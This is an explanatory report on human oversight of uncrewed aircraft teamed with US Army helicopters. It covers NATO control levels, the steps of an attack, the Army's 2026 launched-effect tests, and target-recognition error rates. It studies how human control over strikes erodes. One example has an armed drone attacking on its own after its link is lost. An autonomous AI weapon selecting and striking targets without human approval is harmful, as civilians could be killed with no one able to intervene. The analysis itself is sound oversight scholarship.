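# Human oversight in manned-unmanned teaming: workload, control handoff and meaningful human control

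## Manned-unmanned teaming and its levels of control

Manned-unmanned teaming is the use of crewed and uncrewed vehicles on one mission, with people in the crewed vehicle directing the uncrewed ones or using the data they collect. In the air, it usually pairs a helicopter or fighter jet with uncrewed aircraft that scout ahead, jam radars, act as decoys or carry weapons. This lets the crew stay farther from danger, because it can see what is behind a ridge before flying there and send uncrewed aircraft on tasks that would otherwise put the crew at risk.

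According to *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026), the US Army first teamed attack helicopters with uncrewed aircraft in 2006, when an Apache battalion in Iraq worked with Task Force ODIN, a unit that hunted for roadside bombs and high-value targets. Newer uncrewed aircraft can fly much of a mission by themselves, and software can mark possible targets in their video. The crew's work therefore shifts from steering and searching to delegating, checking and approving, which raises the question of how much control the crew still has over the use of force.

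### Who does what in an Apache

The AH-64 Apache carries two people. The pilot flies from the rear seat, while the co-pilot gunner sits in front, operates the sensors, and aims and fires the 30 mm cannon, rockets and Hellfire missiles. The U.S. Army fact sheet *AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter* (2014) gives their range as up to 8 kilometres. Both seats have flight and firing controls, so either person can take over the whole aircraft (HowStuffWorks, *Apache Controls*).

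In an Apache crew, the gunner is mostly responsible for the uncrewed aircraft. *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) studied crews in a simulator where the gunner used a pair of grips to point the helicopter's targeting sensor and set the width of its view. The gunner could switch the same grips to control the uncrewed aircraft's sensor, and so had two views of the battlefield to manage.

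The air mission commander is above both of them. *Air Mission Commanders*, an article from about 2016 by Antonides, an Army captain, quotes Army Regulation 95-1, which requires the unit commander to put one crew member in command of all the aircraft whenever two or more operate as one flight. In the counter-insurgency wars, that person decided when and where to refuel, how long the flight could stay on station, which routes to take and what tactics to use against targets, often while also serving as pilot-in-command of one of the helicopters. Antonides wanted the role to grow because a war against a large army would require air mission commanders to direct platoons, companies and even battalions of aircraft instead of pairs. So by the time a gunner studies a vehicle on a screen, someone else has usually decided where the flight will be and how it will attack.

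### What the data link carries

A data link connects a terminal in the uncrewed aircraft by radio to a terminal at the controlling station, which may be on the ground or in another aircraft. The aircraft sends sensor video, metadata such as where and when the video was recorded, and reports on its own condition. The station sends commands for the sensor, the other payload and the route.

Apache helicopters have had two versions of manned-unmanned teaming equipment. The older AH-64D received video and could pass it on to another Apache or to troops on the ground. The AH-64E has a two-way link with a range of more than 50 kilometres, according to *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014), whose author was then the Army's product manager for Apache sensors. During a 2013 test in California, a Gray Eagle, a large uncrewed aircraft that can carry weapons, sent video to an Apache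 cockpit more than 100 kilometres away. Without leaving its assembly area, the crew used the video to coordinate artillery fire that destroyed the target.

Jamming, terrain or equipment failure can cut the link between operator and aircraft. NATO's Standardization Agreement 4586, on control systems for uncrewed aircraft, provides for this with "rules of safety", emergency actions that the operator picks while planning the mission. A typical one is to fly a pre-programmed route home. A person therefore still chooses what the aircraft does when out of contact, but does so beforehand, without knowing what the aircraft will meet.

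### The five levels of interoperability

The same agreement contains the scale that most writing on the subject uses. NATO ratified the first edition in 2004, by the account of Rossetti (2020), in *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, an article for the alliance's air power centre. Its purpose is an engineering one: to let one unit's or one nation's control station work with another's aircraft. A draft of the third edition (a fourth followed in 2017) defines five levels:

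- Level 1 is indirect receipt of what the sensor collects. The crew gets pictures second-hand, for instance through a ground station. If it wants another angle it has to ask someone.
- Level 2 is direct receipt. Video comes straight from the uncrewed aircraft into the cockpit, while other people fly that aircraft and point its camera.
- Level 3 is control and monitoring of the payload. The gunner now points the camera, and operators on the ground go on flying the aircraft.
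- Level 4 is control and monitoring of the aircraft itself, except for launch and recovery. The crew can send it somewhere else, normally by setting waypoints, which are points on a map for it to fly to.
- Level 5 is control and monitoring of launch and recovery.

The AH-64E works at levels 2 to 4, so a ground unit still has to launch and land the Gray Eagle. In *The Apache's Sidekick*, Army trainer Smith describes level 4 as full control except for take-off and landing, and says the crew can assign its "unmanned wingman" to reconnaissance, surveillance or targeting over a large area.

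The third edition treats the levels as independent of one another, so a crew could control either the aircraft or its sensor without the other. A system can even offer only monitoring or only control at a given level. An early NATO briefing slide, FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, had instead presented each level as including the one below it, so that level 4 was level 3 plus control of the aircraft.

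Weapons have no level of their own, and accounts of the Apache place them at different levels. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft*, a report on the 2012 operational test, puts control of the uncrewed aircraft's sensors and weapons at level 3. Breaking Defense puts launching its weapons at level 4, and Army Times' *Army's multidomain battle brings manned-unmanned teaming to the fore* (2017) likewise lists the weapons payload among the things a gunner controls at that level. NATO's own glossary supports AIN's placement, since it defines payload to include weapons along with sensors, chaff and pamphlets. That grouping is sensible for a standard about connectors and message formats, but it means that the command to turn a camera and the command to release a missile can share a level, so a crew's level is a poor guide to its part in a decision to kill.

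A level of control also does not show what crews do in practice. Breaking Defense reported that an Apache battalion using uncrewed aircraft in Afghanistan watched their video more often than it took control of their sensors, and took control of the aircraft themselves only in training. Even the pairing was improvised and "all depended on who showed up."

### Why launched effects fit the scale badly

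In 2025 the Army gave up a ten-year effort to team Apaches with the Shadow, a smaller uncrewed aircraft that needed a runway and its own platoon of operators. It now puts much of its hope in launched effects. *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach* (Marino, 2026) describes these as small uncrewed aircraft or payloads, launched from the air or the ground to detect, identify and target threats. It also calls them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. An Apache released one, an Altius 700, in an Army experiment described in *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* (Daniels, 2026).

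NATO wrote levels 3 to 5 for a crew that borrows an aircraft from the unit that owns it. A launched effect launches from the crew's own helicopter, so there may be no other operator to borrow it from. Level 5, the fullest control on NATO's scale, also combines launch with recovery. An Apache crew launches a launched effect by releasing it, so the crew performs the launch part of level 5 before steering anything, and may never recover the aircraft.

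The mismatch grows after release. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System*, the Pentagon test office's entry on the programme for fiscal year 2024, describes aircraft that take new tasks in flight, work in groups, and redistribute the work when the group loses or gains a member. They are meant to carry out missions without an operator's direct intervention. A crew that works this way assigns a task, such as "watch this road", and lets the aircraft control its own route and camera. The scale has no level for assigning a task. Because the third edition separates the levels, an engineer could still accurately describe such a crew as having level 2 plus the launch half of level 5, but that description would omit how much the aircraft decides for itself.

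A launched effect that destroys itself in hitting its target is hard to classify. NATO counts expendable aircraft as uncrewed aircraft but excludes cruise missiles, and a small aircraft that finds a vehicle and dives into it resembles both.

### The steps of an attack

"Control" can mean control of the flight path, of the sensor, or of the decision to use force, and a crew can have any of these without the others. The Apache crew in the 2013 test did not need to steer the Gray Eagle to direct artillery at what its sensor showed. A ground operator may fly an aircraft but have no authority over the use of its missiles. These kinds of control can also be combined. Van Riper reports that Apache crews used the uncrewed aircraft's sensor as the line of sight for their own weapons, so the direction in which the gunner pointed a distant camera directly affected where a missile would go.

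Dividing the attack into steps makes it easier to see which kind of control is at stake:

1. Finding: noticing that something is there.
2. Identifying: working out what it is, and whether it is military at all.
3. Selecting: choosing this object, among those present, as the one to attack.
4. Approving: giving permission to use force against it.
5. Striking: releasing the weapon, or sending the aircraft itself into the target.
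6. Assessing: checking what the strike did.

NATO's glossary groups finding, identifying and locating a target under the term "target acquisition", and has a separate term for damage assessment. It has no entry for selecting a target or approving a strike. The agreement covers equipment and, by design, leaves each country to decide how to operate it.

In a traditional Apache attack, the gunner may do several of these steps within a few seconds and through one sight, hardly noticing where one ends and the next begins. Uncrewed aircraft separate the steps. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) describes an Army experiment in July 2026 in which two launched effects found and identified the threat and a third struck it. Selecting a target and approving a strike are easy to confuse once software is involved. If a program proposes one vehicle out of six and a gunner agrees, the gunner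 has approved a strike on a target that the program selected.

### In the loop and on the loop

In such a sequence, a human is "in the loop" when the system must wait for that person to act before it continues. A human is "on the loop" when the system continues by itself while the person watches and can step in to stop it. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

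Both phrases are imprecise unless they are tied to a specific step, because a person can be out of the loop for navigation, on it for searching and in it for approval, all in one flight. NATO's glossary uses "man-in-the-loop" in its definition of control by waypoints, which covers the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons together and does not separate a command to fly somewhere from a decision to use force. When the test office said that launched effects need no operator "in the loop", it was describing a programme whose first payloads were a decoy and a scouting sensor. The office also noted that the programme was not meant to give the Army a lethal option. Skelley (2026), in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*, calls the wider family of launched effects, which can also carry out strikes, "autonomous or semi-autonomous" without specifying which functions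 those words cover.

### An example in three versions

In this invented case, an Apache crew is waiting behind a ridge. Enemy armour is suspected on a road some way beyond it, so the crew sends a launched effect to look. This unmanned aircraft can strike as well as scout.

In version A, the gunner watches the video, picks out a vehicle and orders the strike, and the aircraft carries it out. In version B, software marks a vehicle on the gunner's screen as a target, and the gunner has seconds to approve. In version C, the crew authorises attacks on one type of vehicle, within a set area, for 20 minutes. The launched effect searches and strikes within those limits, and the link may fail at any point.

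| Step | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Gunner | Software | Software |
| Identifying | Gunner | Software, with a quick check by the gunner | Software |
| Selecting | Gunner | Software | Software |
| Approving | Gunner, for one vehicle | Gunner, for one vehicle, in seconds | Crew, in advance, for a type, an area and a time |
| Striking | Launched effect | Launched effect | Launched effect |
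| Assessing | Gunner, if a camera is still there | Gunner, if a camera is still there | Gunner, if the link and a camera are still there |

The aircraft delivers the strike in all three cases. In A and B the gunner is in the loop to approve it, so a bare record of the two attacks might look the same, showing one vehicle and one human decision. The two decisions differ in what the gunner knew. In A the gunner had followed the vehicle from the start, while in B the gunner first saw it as a marked box on a screen, after the time allowed for the decision had started to run.

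In Version C, the human decision comes before anyone has seen a target. While the link holds, the crew is on the loop and can call the aircraft off. If the link drops in the sixth minute, the crew is neither in the loop nor on it for the remaining fourteen minutes, unless someone decided before release that losing contact would cancel the authorisation. If a bus full of civilians turned onto the road in the seventh minute, the crew could not see it or pass on a warning.

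## What crews hand over to launched effects

Between 2006 and 2025, US Army helicopter crews gained more control over uncrewed aircraft, at least on paper. In Iraq, they used information from other soldiers' uncrewed aircraft. Ten years later, the Army wanted an Apache gunner to be able to take over an uncrewed aircraft from the front seat. Launched effects reverse that trend because the crew gives an order and the uncrewed aircraft then flies, searches and sometimes attacks with much less help.

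### Task Force ODIN in Iraq

ODIN stood for "Observe, Detect, Identify, and Neutralize". A.T. Ball, the colonel whose brigade paired the unit with an Apache battalion in 2006, told Steckler that using crewed and uncrewed aircraft together raised the rate of successful missions by as much as 15 percent. Ball counted a mission as successful if the unit killed the enemy without American casualties. This is a commander's estimate of his own unit's work. ODIN was also changing its equipment during this time, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from the pairing.

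Ball credited the results to flexibility. Soldiers modified hardware and software as they went, and equipped uncrewed aircraft to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach. They also flew armed aircraft and an early version of the Shadow, which played only a limited role.

Loose pairing of this kind also worked in Afghanistan in the mid-2010s, for the Apache battalion whose crews mostly watched video. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Pat Davis, told Breaking Defense that uncrewed aircraft had helped his AH-64E crews in some 60 percent of their direct-fire missions, although he commanded none himself. Crews could see a place or an enemy on video well before they arrived. Davis still thought that a person on the scene could understand it better by "seeing it, smelling it, hearing it". He also valued uncrewed aircraft because they let his crews stay too far away to be seen or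 heard, but a crew at that distance has only the sensor's view to judge by.

### Ten years of Apaches and Shadows

In the mid-2010s, the Army put Apache helicopters and Shadow drones into the same squadrons, under one commander, for the first time. It was retiring the Kiowa Warrior, a small scout helicopter, and needed a replacement to scout for the Apaches. The Shadow was available and cost less than the armed Gray Eagle. Textron, which makes the Shadow, advertised that Apache crews could watch the drone's live video in the cockpit and take control of it from the front seat.

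Steckler, who joined one of these squadrons as an officer in 2016, says the Apache and the Shadow could hardly operate together. Apache crews trained to launch at a moment's notice, fly from rough ground and avoid detection. The Shadow took off slowly, needed a solid runway and sounded like a lawnmower. It also could not fly in winds that Apaches routinely handled. Some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East.

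Apache pilots and Shadow operators were also mismatched. The pilots were officers and warrant officers who had trained in Alabama, while the operators were enlisted soldiers who had a shorter course in Arizona, lower pay and the usual chores of their rank. Apache crews were already busy in the cockpit, and basic oversights such as badly placed antennas gave them little reason to use the Shadow. When a Shadow crashed, the unit investigated almost as thoroughly as it would the loss of a crewed helicopter, so soldiers had good reason not to experiment.

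Steckler traces much of this to culture. Senior aviators saw uncrewed aircraft as accessories for pilots, so they chose a familiar machine that would make Apache crews' job easier and kept the programme going for years. When mid-level officers questioned it, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. In 2021, the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, largely for its work with the Shadow. The squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in training contrived to suit the Shadow's limits.

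This is one insider's account, and he uses it to argue for changes in how the Army recruits and trains. He gives no figures for how often crews used the Shadow or how often the equipment failed. His account is more believable because he is criticising work that won his own unit an award. The gunnery story is a reason for caution about later tests, because a team can pass a demanding test if the organisers remove the conditions in which it would fail.

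### New units for launched effects

The Army has since disbanded the air cavalry squadrons and retired the Shadow. It is now forming launched-effect companies inside Apache battalions. It formed one in Ansbach, Germany, in November 2025 and another at Fort Drum, New York, in December. The Fort Drum battalion's commander expects the company to scout, jam, act as a decoy and deliver lethal strikes alongside three Apache companies (Andrews, 2025, *10th Mountain Division activates cutting‑edge UAS and launched effects company*).

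Foxtrot Troop at Fort Riley, Kansas, began work on 23 January 2026 and took over the role of a former Apache squadron. DVIDS's official announcement, *Activation of Foxtrot Company, 1st Attack Battalion, 1st Combat Aviation Brigade* (2026), describes the unit as "extending the eyes and ears of Apache pilots", which is close to the supporting role that Steckler blames for the Shadow's failure. Others in the Army are more ambitious. Lieutenant Colonel Hunter Gray, a product manager in Army aviation, told Marino that launched effects would turn uncrewed aircraft from "tools" into "teammates".

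Forming a new company is weak evidence of a new capability. LaRue's (2025) *Foxtrot Company, 2-159th Attack Battalion Activates* reports that the soldiers in Germany were still preparing for their aircraft when their company formed. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Deploys Apache Helicopter Drone Wingmen in New Launched Effects Unit* notes that the Army had not publicly named the aircraft or payloads for Fort Riley.

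It is also unclear who will control the unmanned aircraft. DVIDS describes systems that Foxtrot Troop's soldiers will operate and that can act "autonomously or under the control of aviation crews". An Apache gunner might therefore direct the unmanned aircraft, or might only receive what it finds while a soldier from the troop directs it. Defense.info's *The U.S. Army and the Launched Effects Effort* (2024) describes the same choice for the Army's planned tiltrotor, whose crew could operate a launched effect itself or use data from one that somebody else had launched. Using someone else's data gives the crew less work but also less control over where the sensors point.

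### A mission from tasking to end of flight

The Army's accounts of its recent tests give a rough picture of how a launched-effect mission would run. They cover the Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM), the armed version of the medium-range launched effect, most fully. The LRPM combines an Altius 700, a small aircraft made by Anduril, with a payload designed by the Army. *Responsible Speed* (Lawson, Losole and Smith, 2025) lists the payload's main parts as a warhead, a seeker to guide the weapon, target-acquisition software and technology for attacking several targets at once.

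In **tasking**, a person, who may not be in the helicopter crew, decides what the aircraft should look for and where. The Army envisions the LRPM as a division-level asset (Roaten, 2026, *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*), so the order could come from a headquarters far above the crew that carries the weapon. The aircraft does nothing by itself at this stage. The Army's accounts include no example of an order, so it is unclear whether one would name a single vehicle, a type of vehicle or only an area. A broader order would leave the aircraft more to decide later.

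**Release.** The crew flies to a launch point, behind cover if possible, and fires the unmanned aircraft from a launcher that the Army designed for both Apaches and Black Hawks. This step most clearly belongs to the crew. It remains unclear whether releasing an armed aircraft also authorizes it to attack. If it does, the crew makes its last decision before the aircraft's sensors have detected anything.

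**Transit.** The aircraft flies itself towards the search area, and the crew or another operator can direct it on the way. *The U.S. Army’s PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy* (Ames, 2026) gives the LRPM a range of more than 290 kilometres. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) gives the armed Altius a range of up to 160 kilometres and a flight time of 75 minutes. Both ranges far exceed the roughly 50 kilometres that Van Riper gave for the Apache's link to a Gray Eagle, so a crew that wants to stay in contact for the whole flight would probably need a relay. The Army has not explained what an armed aircraft does if the link fails.

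A launched effect points its own sensor, and its software searches for targets. Ballew says the job of the scouting versions is to "detect, identify, locate, and report". In the Shadow programme, a person was supposed to watch the video and identify targets. With launched effects, the crew may have no part in identification, and Ballew does not mention anyone checking an identification before the aircraft reports it.

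At Project Convergence Capstone 6, a July 2026 experiment in California, the scouting aircraft sent target coordinates to a corps, the headquarters above several divisions. The corps could use them to decide on further attacks, so reports can go beyond the crew that launched the aircraft. Ballew mentions coordinates but no pictures, so an officer at the corps may have little evidence to check.

Some launched effects only relay messages. In 2020, the Army told Janes that the Altius 600, a smaller relative of the Altius 700, had extended a radio network by 61.9 kilometres. Once a relay aircraft is in position, the crew has little to supervise. An armed aircraft flies into its target, and the human's role depends on how the operator has set up the aircraft.

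Ames calls the LRPM "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)". In US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, while "human on the loop" refers to supervised autonomous weapons, which can select targets by themselves (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If Ames uses both terms in their official sense, the LRPM has one mode in which a person selects the target and another in which the weapon does. He may instead mean only that somebody can watch the attack and call it off after a person has selected the target. Ames does not explain which he means.

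**End of flight.** A strike destroys the launched effect that carries it out. Marino calls launched effects "semi-expendable", so a scouting version might come back, but the Army's accounts do not describe a crew recovering one. A scout still in the air could show the crew what a strike had hit. Without one, the crew might know only that the attacking aircraft had stopped transmitting.

### The tests of 2026

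Two of the Army's four main tests of the Altius 700 in 2026 involved no target, as far as its published accounts show. *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the June test.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Launched from | What the Army reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Yuma, Arizona | Apache | A launch, less than six months after work began (Daniels) | What the crew did after release |
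| 2 and 4 May | Tan-Tan, Morocco | Ground | Simultaneous strikes by two and then three LRPMs, with one-to-many control (Ames) | How the operator chose the targets |
| June | Fort A.P. Hill, Virginia | Black Hawk | Crews "launched and controlled" several aircraft (U.S. Army) | What "controlled" involved |
| July | Fort Irwin, California | Black Hawk | Two scouts found a threat and an LRPM struck it (Ballew) | Who selected the target and approved the strike |

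The Apache launch demonstrated only the first minutes of a mission. Daniels, who manages Apache development for the Army, calls it "an experimental event". He describes the new reconnaissance and strike reach as a future benefit of the integration, not a capability the crew used that day. Anduril (2026) gave a similar account in a press release, though it dated the launch to March.

The June test went further, because Black Hawk crews controlled several aircraft after releasing them. Rodney Davis, an Army aviation executive, called it the first time an Army helicopter had launched more than one. The Army had launched six Altius 600s at once in 2020, but from a mix of Black Hawks, a ground rail and a truck. Davis also said the network held at "extended ranges", but he gave no distance.

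In Morocco, one operator on the ground handled up to three weapons in flight. This is the best public evidence that a person can direct several LRPMs at once, but the operator did not have a helicopter to fly or defend. An Apache gunner would have to attend to the helicopter as well as the weapons. Army Recognition raised this concern about workload after the Yuma launch.

Most accuracy results come from the manufacturer. According to Militarnyi, Anduril announced that its armed Altius scored six direct hits in six missions in Utah in 2024, including one on a mock-up of an anti-aircraft missile system. A hit on a mock-up shows that the aircraft can reach and strike a target on a range, but it is poor evidence that the software could tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck parked outside a village.

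### Who chose the target at Capstone 6

The July 2026 strike is the closest public example of the division of work that launched effects are supposed to allow. Cenciotti (2026) wrote in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* that the crew used the aircraft to "autonomously find the target, pass data across the formation, and strike". Militarnyi gave much the same account and attributed it to a post and video by Anduril, which has an interest in making its product look capable.

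"Autonomously" in Cenciotti's sentence clearly covers finding the target, but it is uncertain whether it also covers choosing to attack. None of the published accounts identifies who selected the target or who approved the strike. Ballew, writing for the Army, mentions no people in the key sentence: once "a target was identified", the armed version "was called upon to finish the mission".

Someone above the Black Hawk crew probably made the decision. Ballew writes that the coordinates went to the corps, and that this allowed rapid decisions about further attacks. Sending coordinates that far up would make little sense if the aircraft or the crew were going to decide anyway. This reading also fits the official meaning of "semi-autonomous", under which a person must select the target or group of targets. But Ballew is describing how the network worked in general, and he never says that an officer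 at the corps approved this particular strike.

A separate demonstration at the same event is harder to explain in this way. A crewed aircraft launched an LRPM that, in Ballew's words, "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat". A person may have already chosen the target, so that the seeker only had to recognise it on arrival. Many guided missiles work like this, and US policy counts them as semi-autonomous. Alternatively, the crew may have sent the weapon to an area where its software chose what to hit. Ballew's description fits both cases, but the crew would have made a much larger decision in the first.

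The test-range setting also limits what either strike can show. Organisers normally choose the targets in advance and keep everyone else away. The software may have found the target without help, but it probably did not have to choose between a military vehicle and a civilian one, and nobody had to overrule it.

### Whether launched effects reached units in 2026

In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to field uncrewed systems and launched effects "in every Division by the end of 2026", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Gray repeated that goal in May 2026 and extended it to the Army's multi-domain task forces. Skelley reported a plan to field the helicopter launcher by late 2026.

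As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have announced meeting either goal. Its dates for the helicopter equipment had already become less firm. In July, Ballew wrote that units could use the launcher and its control system "as early as FY27", which began on 1 October 2026. That overlaps with the earlier date but allows a delay of many months. Ballew gave the same fiscal year for the LRPM. Ames expected LRPM fielding to begin by the end of 2027 and called that ahead of schedule.

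The Army could meet the goal for divisions by the deadline without putting launched effects on any helicopter, which would leave Apache crews with none to launch. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Army Selects AEVEX Atlas for Initial Launched Effects Fielding* reported that the Army chose AEVEX's Atlas for its first short-range launched effects. Infantry soldiers had already tried the Atlas in Washington state in August 2025. Buchanan and Thovson (2026) named three suppliers of the long-range version in *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects* and promised deliveries during 2026.

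On 2 October, the Army grounded about 400 of its roughly 700 Apaches because of concerns about their transmissions. Army Times' *Latest AH-64 Apache grounding likely to last months, officials say* (2026) reported that the order affected aircraft in every active-duty and National Guard Apache unit. The order has no direct connection to launched effects, but crews cannot practise launching them from grounded helicopters.

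### Teaming at Airbus and in the US Air Force

Airbus Helicopters' approach is less ambitious than the US Army's, but the company has demonstrated more of it with crews. Its HTeaming kit lets a helicopter crew control an uncrewed aircraft in flight from a tablet. The kit also includes a modem, four antennas and software. It can work separately from the helicopter's own mission system, so an operator can add it without rebuilding the cockpit. According to *The future of flight* (Cowan, 2026), an Airbus H145 took control of an uncrewed aircraft in 2018, Airbus joined a full-scale European trial in 2024, and in 2025 it teamed an H135M helicopter with a Flexrotor, a small uncrewed aircraft, for the Spanish Navy.

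In the current version, one crew directs one aircraft. Airbus expected to start selling this version later in 2026, and promises control of several aircraft in "the near future". Emmanuel Huberdeau, an Airbus spokesperson, told Cowan that this will require AI, because the crew must be able to give an order and leave the aircraft to carry it out. He also expects AI to analyse and condense what the aircraft send back. The crew would then not have to watch several video feeds, but software would select what they see.

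Other manufacturers make similar promises. Sikorsky's Ramsey Bentley expects pilots to become "mission managers of multiple uncrewed assets". He cited an April 2025 wildfire test with a Black Hawk that can fly without a pilot. Cowan writes that a human operator controlled the helicopter remotely, while Bentley says that it fought the fire "fully autonomously". Both could be true if the operator set the task and software did the flying, but readers can't reliably tell from the word "autonomous" what people did in a test. Leonardo, which also took part in the European trial, was more cautious and called teaming a "workload generator" as well as an advantage.

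The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets, much larger than launched effects, that fly with crewed fighters. They take off from runways, so people on the ground handle the launch and landing. The pilot of a single-seat fighter has no gunner to manage the uncrewed jets and could hardly steer a second aircraft by hand, so the pilot must mostly assign tasks and supervise. Anduril won a contract for the programme a few weeks before July 2026, according to Novelly (2026), *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*. The award shows that the Air Force is prepared to buy such aircraft, but not who would select a target during a mission.

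In July 2026, Anduril presented Thunder, a proposed uncrewed attack tiltrotor that it wants to sell to the Army. *Thunderstruck* (Simkins, 2026) describes Thunder as a partner for current and future attack helicopters. The aircraft would revive the Shadow programme's idea of flying a separate uncrewed aircraft with the Apache, but software would replace most of the Shadow's operators.

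## How target recognition software cues a crew

Aided target recognition is the US Army's name for software that detects, labels or ranks possible targets in sensor data for a person to judge. The software produces cues, which are marks, labels or alerts that direct the person's attention to possible targets. The marked box in version B of the earlier example was a cue.

### From the sensor to the screen

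A cue starts with an image, often infrared, which records heat and so works at night. In November 2023 the Army chose two companies to develop infrared and electronic-warfare payloads for launched effects (Demarest, 2023, *Lockheed, Northrop win US Army contract for spy gear on launched drones*). In an infrared image, a vehicle with a hot engine may appear as a bright patch on a cooler road. From far away the patch covers very few pixels, which limits every later step.

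The software that examines the image is usually a neural network, a program with layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers give it many images in which people have boxed and named each object, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces matching boxes and names. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the resulting software as able to detect, track and label objects, provided that they are in its digital library. If a type of vehicle is not in the library, the software will give it a wrong label or none.

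The software might draw a box around a vehicle on a road and score it 0.81 for "tank" and 0.12 for "truck". The box is the detection, "tank" is the class label, and 0.81 is the confidence score. The score may not be a probability, even though it looks like one. Unless developers have compared scores with results, nobody knows whether 81 of every 100 boxes with that score contain tanks.

The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold someone has set, such as 0.6, and the gunner never learns that those boxes existed. It may rank the remaining boxes by confidence, distance, or a list that puts air defences above trucks. A gunner in a hurry may look at only the first few, so when the software ranks by danger, a tactical judgement that somebody made before the flight can affect which boxes the gunner checks.

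Finally, the gunner sees a box in live video, a symbol on a map, or a cropped still picture with a label. Coordinates alone would not show the gunner the target or its surroundings. A cropped picture shows the target, uses little of the data link's capacity, and takes only a moment to check. But cropping removes the surroundings, so the gunner might see a tank without the farmhouse beside it.

### What a label leaves open

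Going from an image to a justified attack requires four separate judgements: whether an object is there, what kind of object it is, whether it is hostile, and whether attacking it would be lawful. Software can make the first two, though with errors. It can help with the third, but an image does not contain enough information for the fourth.

Target recognition software often sorts vehicles into only broad classes. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) uses three classes for vehicles in real battlefield video: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, merged tanks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class to test software trained on civilian images. They point out that a human operator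 would then have to judge how threatening each vehicle was.

Identifying a vehicle as hostile requires knowing who is using it. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72 tanks, so a correct label of "T-72" would not distinguish friend from enemy. Software could compare the vehicle's position with the reported positions of friendly units, but those reports may be late or incomplete. The same problem arises with people. For their 2024 experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues told trainee officers that civilians in the area carried weapons and that the officers could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A correct label of "rifle" would not be enough to justify firing there.

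A mark around a person does not make it easier to tell friend from enemy unless it shows which side the person is on. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested 40 US soldiers guarding a checkpoint in virtual reality, who had to use camouflage patterns to judge whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. They misjudged 31 percent of friends and 15 percent of enemies, and marking the approaching soldier did not reduce errors overall. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) also treated detection and identification as separate tasks for soldiers.

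Whether an attack is lawful also depends on facts such as whether the tank's crew is surrendering and how many civilians the strike would probably kill. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants therefore requires more than a correct class label.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The software scores a hit when it marks a target and a miss when it fails to mark one. Marking anything else is a false alarm, and leaving it unmarked is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold for marking an object produces more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

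Signal detection theory separates the quality of a detector from the place where someone has set its threshold. In its simplest form, the scores of targets and the scores of other objects form two bell curves of equal width that partly overlap. **Sensitivity**, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The **criterion**, *c*, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

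*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For software that marks 90 percent of targets and 5 percent of everything else, *d′* is 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93, and *c* is about 0.18. The positive *c* here means that the software is slightly biased against marking.

Moving the software's threshold changes its criterion, *c*, but not its sensitivity, *d′*. Raising *d′* requires better software or better images, for instance from flying closer. Signal detection theory also describes people, so a gunner who checks the software's cues adds a second stage with its own sensitivity and criterion.

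The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error can do. If a gunner checks every mark, a false alarm may waste only a few seconds, while a missed missile launcher could destroy the helicopter, which favours a low threshold. If an aircraft attacks whatever it marks, as in version C of the earlier example, a false alarm can kill a bus full of people. A setting that makes sense for a scout could therefore be disastrous in an armed aircraft running the same software.

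### A worked case with 200 vehicles

The software might scan 200 vehicles, of which 5 are targets. If it finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly marks 5 percent of the other vehicles, it produces on average 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true cues and 195 × 0.05 = 9.75 false ones. Only about 32 percent of the cues (4.5 of 14.25) are then correct.

Most of the software's marks are wrong because there are 39 other vehicles for every target. The software marks 90 percent of targets and only 5 percent of other vehicles, but 5 percent of that much larger group is more vehicles than 90 percent of the targets.

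The middle row of this table is the case above. The other rows keep the same sensitivity and move only the threshold.

| Threshold | Targets marked | Other vehicles marked | True cues | Missed targets | False cues | Cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 19% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 37 | 12% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 32% |
| High | 73% | 1% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 65% |

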